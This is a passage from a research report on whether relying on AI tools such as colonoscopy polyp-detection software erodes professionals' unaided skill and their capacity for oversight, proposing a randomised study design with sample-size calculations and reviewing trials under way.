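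Even a surrogate that passed might stop working once people acted on it. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example that once cholesterol is known to predict heart disease, drug companies look for ways to lower it directly, and the old relationship between cholesterol and heart disease may no longer hold. If the software company rewarded reviewers for never referring a change to a colleague, they would refer fewer changes and approve more that they didn't understand.

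How well people perform while using AI is a poor measure of how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT clearly improved participants' essays but had no detectable effect on how much they learned.

### A scale of conclusions

The inference about oversight combines several conclusions that need different evidence. The table lists the minimum evidence for each. These minimums are this report's own proposal, not an accepted standard.

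| Conclusion | Minimum evidence | Closest evidence so far | Has anyone met the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use can lower later unaided performance | One sound randomised comparison, with any people and any task | Second fraction experiment, programming experiment | Yes for missed learning, no for loss of an existing skill |
| It does so in trained professionals | The same comparison among professionals doing their own work | Polish colonoscopy study (a fall, but not randomised), patent lawyers (randomised, but a gain) | No |
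| The loss lasts | Unaided tests before AI use and after a break from it, with a comparison group tested at the same times | Chess players, Norwegian endoscopists (no comparison group) | Yes for learners, no for professionals |
| The loss has a given size | Several precise studies in similar workplaces, covering different amounts of AI use | None | No |
| The loss endangers oversight | A count of known errors that get past the whole system, compared with the same system when reviewers have kept in practice | Experiments with wrong AI advice, pilots given false instrument readings | No |

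*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also ranks experiments, but by how well researchers controlled the way people used AI. Its second tier includes Liu's experiments and Contractor and Reyes's, because participants in both chose whether to ask for answers or explanations. The ranking is useful for learning which way of using AI does harm, but an experiment could rank at the top without involving any professionals.

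The rows don't strictly build on one another. The chess experiment found a lasting gap, but in learners. The Polish study found a fall in performance among professionals, but can't show whether it outlasted their use of the software. The two results can't be combined to show a lasting loss in professionals, because that would require finding both the fall and its persistence in the same people.

In a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. There are now Norwegian results on the same question, but they are too imprecise to settle it.

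Studies of pilots come closest to providing the evidence needed to show a lasting loss of skill in professionals, if the cause is a lack of practice. Applying their results to AI requires showing that using AI deprives people of practice as long-haul schedules deprive pilots of it. This is disputed in the case of the engineer, who reads code every day.

The conclusion in the last row is the hardest to support because it concerns a whole system, including any second reviewer and automatic checks. Casner and colleagues measured how pilots dealt with faulty instruments, which is close to real oversight, but they had no earlier scores for comparison. The experiments with wrong advice show that people miss an AI's errors during the experiment. Neither kind of study shows that years of using automation made people miss more errors.

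### A study that could decide the matter

A single large study could supply most of the missing evidence on professionals. Colonoscopy is the best place to start because the earlier studies provide realistic numbers. The study would recruit experienced endoscopists who have never used CADe, measure their unaided detection rates, and randomly assign them to three groups.

| Group | First year | Second year |
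|---|---|---|
| Software first | CADe in all examinations except tests | No CADe |
| Software later | No CADe | CADe in all examinations except tests |
| Regular practice | CADe, except on one unaided day a week | No CADe |

Because the order in which the groups get the software is random, a busy winter or a change in the patients would affect all three groups alike. The main weakness of the Polish study was that such changes could have explained its results. The first year gives the cleanest comparison, since anyone who lost a skill that year would carry the loss into the second.

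Everyone would work unaided for a test period after six months and again after twelve, to show whether any loss was growing or levelling off. They would be tested again three months into the second year, when two of the groups had stopped using the software. Long tests would give precise results, but because unaided work is also practice, they would make the first group similar to the third.

Researchers can't plant polyps in patients, so the study would also need recorded examinations with known polyps. In some recordings, the researchers would remove the box the software draws around a polyp to see whether endoscopists still found it. A software company could run a similar test by planting bugs in code changes, as long as a safeguard kept those bugs from reaching customers. The company would tell reviewers in advance that some changes were tests, but not which ones.

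The combination of tests matters because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Unaided detection falls while people use the software and recovers after the break | A change in habits or effort |
| It is still lower than in the comparison group months after the break | Deskilling |
| Unaided detection holds up, but people miss unmarked polyps when the software is on | Automation bias |
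| Detection falls in the group that always uses the software, but not in the group with a weekly unaided day | Lack of practice, which the unaided day prevents |

All the participants would be experienced, so the researchers would need a separate group of trainees to study never-skilling. To find out whether oversight was in danger, they would also have to track how many of the missed errors a second check caught.

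### How many examinations it would take

Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. To compare two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of examinations needed in each period is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold together with 80 percent power. For the fall in the Polish study, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent,

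n = 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 822

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 825 examinations per group. The Polish study had 795 and 648 unaided examinations in its two groups, so it was a little small for the effect it reported.

It would be unwise to plan a study around a 6-point fall. Sánchez gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be much smaller, and some of it may not be due to AI. Detecting a fall half as large, from 28.4 to 25.4 percent, would require about 3,400 examinations per period, roughly four times as many as a 6-point fall requires.

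These figures assume that every examination is independent and that nothing else changes between the periods. To account for other changes, researchers need a comparison group and must compare the change in one group with the change in the other. That comparison uses four detection rates, each affected by chance, which again doubles the number of examinations needed.

Endoscopists also differ in how they respond, and examinations by the same person tend to have similar results, which statisticians call clustering. Suppose each endoscopist does 30 unaided examinations in a test period, and the true changes in their detection rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The 5-point figure is a guess, because the existing studies are too small to estimate it well.

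| What the calculation allows for | Examinations per group and period, 6-point fall | Examinations per group and period, 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, comparing two periods | 825 | 3,400 |
| A comparison group as well | 1,700 | 7,000 |
| Different changes in different endoscopists as well | 2,000 | 8,300 |

If each endoscopist does 30 examinations, the bottom row works out to about 68 endoscopists per group for the larger fall and about 276 for the smaller one. The Polish study had 19 endoscopists in all, and the Norwegian study had 13. More examinations per endoscopist would help only up to a point, because a handful of endoscopists can't show how endoscopists in general respond.

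At the pace of the Polish study after the software arrived, an endoscopist would take a little over five weeks to do 30 examinations. That is a lot of unaided practice for participants meant to rely on AI. Researchers could reduce it by testing only a random subset of each group at each point, but they would then need more participants.

Large health systems do have enough examinations. The American veterans' programme, which had already assigned CADe at random, covered about 334,000 of them. If the programme switched the software off for a few weeks at randomly chosen facilities, it could compare unaided detection rates there with rates at facilities that had never had it.

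A study can be much smaller if it uses planted errors, because every test case then contains something to find. To detect a fall from 70 to 50 percent in the share of planted bugs that reviewers catch, the software company would need about 93 planted bugs per group, which 20 reviewers could cover with five bugs each. Detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent would take about 356 per group, or 18 per reviewer. Clustering, which these figures leave out, would raise both numbers, but a company with 40 reviewers could still test for a large loss.

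### Trials under way

No registered trial appears to combine all these parts. The nearest is the University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy training with or without artificial intelligence for endoscopy residents*, which randomly assigns trainees in Larissa, Greece, to learn with or without CADe and later swaps the groups. It measures the share of adenomas they miss at the end of the first year and again after the swap. Where possible, the researchers will also record cancers that patients develop before their next colonoscopy. The trial began in February 2026, with a planned enrolment of 10 trainees.

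Random assignment makes the trial a better test of never-skilling than Orzeszko and colleagues' comparison of six endoscopists. But with five trainees in each group, one or two unusually good trainees could decide the result. And if those who trained with CADe keep it on during the tests, the trial will measure how well the software works rather than what they learned.

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* tested three senior radiologists who had reported on 980 chest scans before they had AI to help them find lung nodules, which are small growths. They then used AI to look for nodules for about 26 months. For the study, they gave up the AI and reread their own old scans without it twice, three months apart.

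Using the same scans each time avoids the Polish study's problem, because the patients are the same. The two rereadings could also help distinguish a temporary habit from a lasting loss. But the design has no comparison group of radiologists who never used AI, and three people are too few to represent a profession. The score is also the share of scans on which a radiologist reported at least one nodule, so a false alarm raises it as much as a correct detection does. A radiologist who reported more nodules out of increased caution over those 26 months would appear to have improved.
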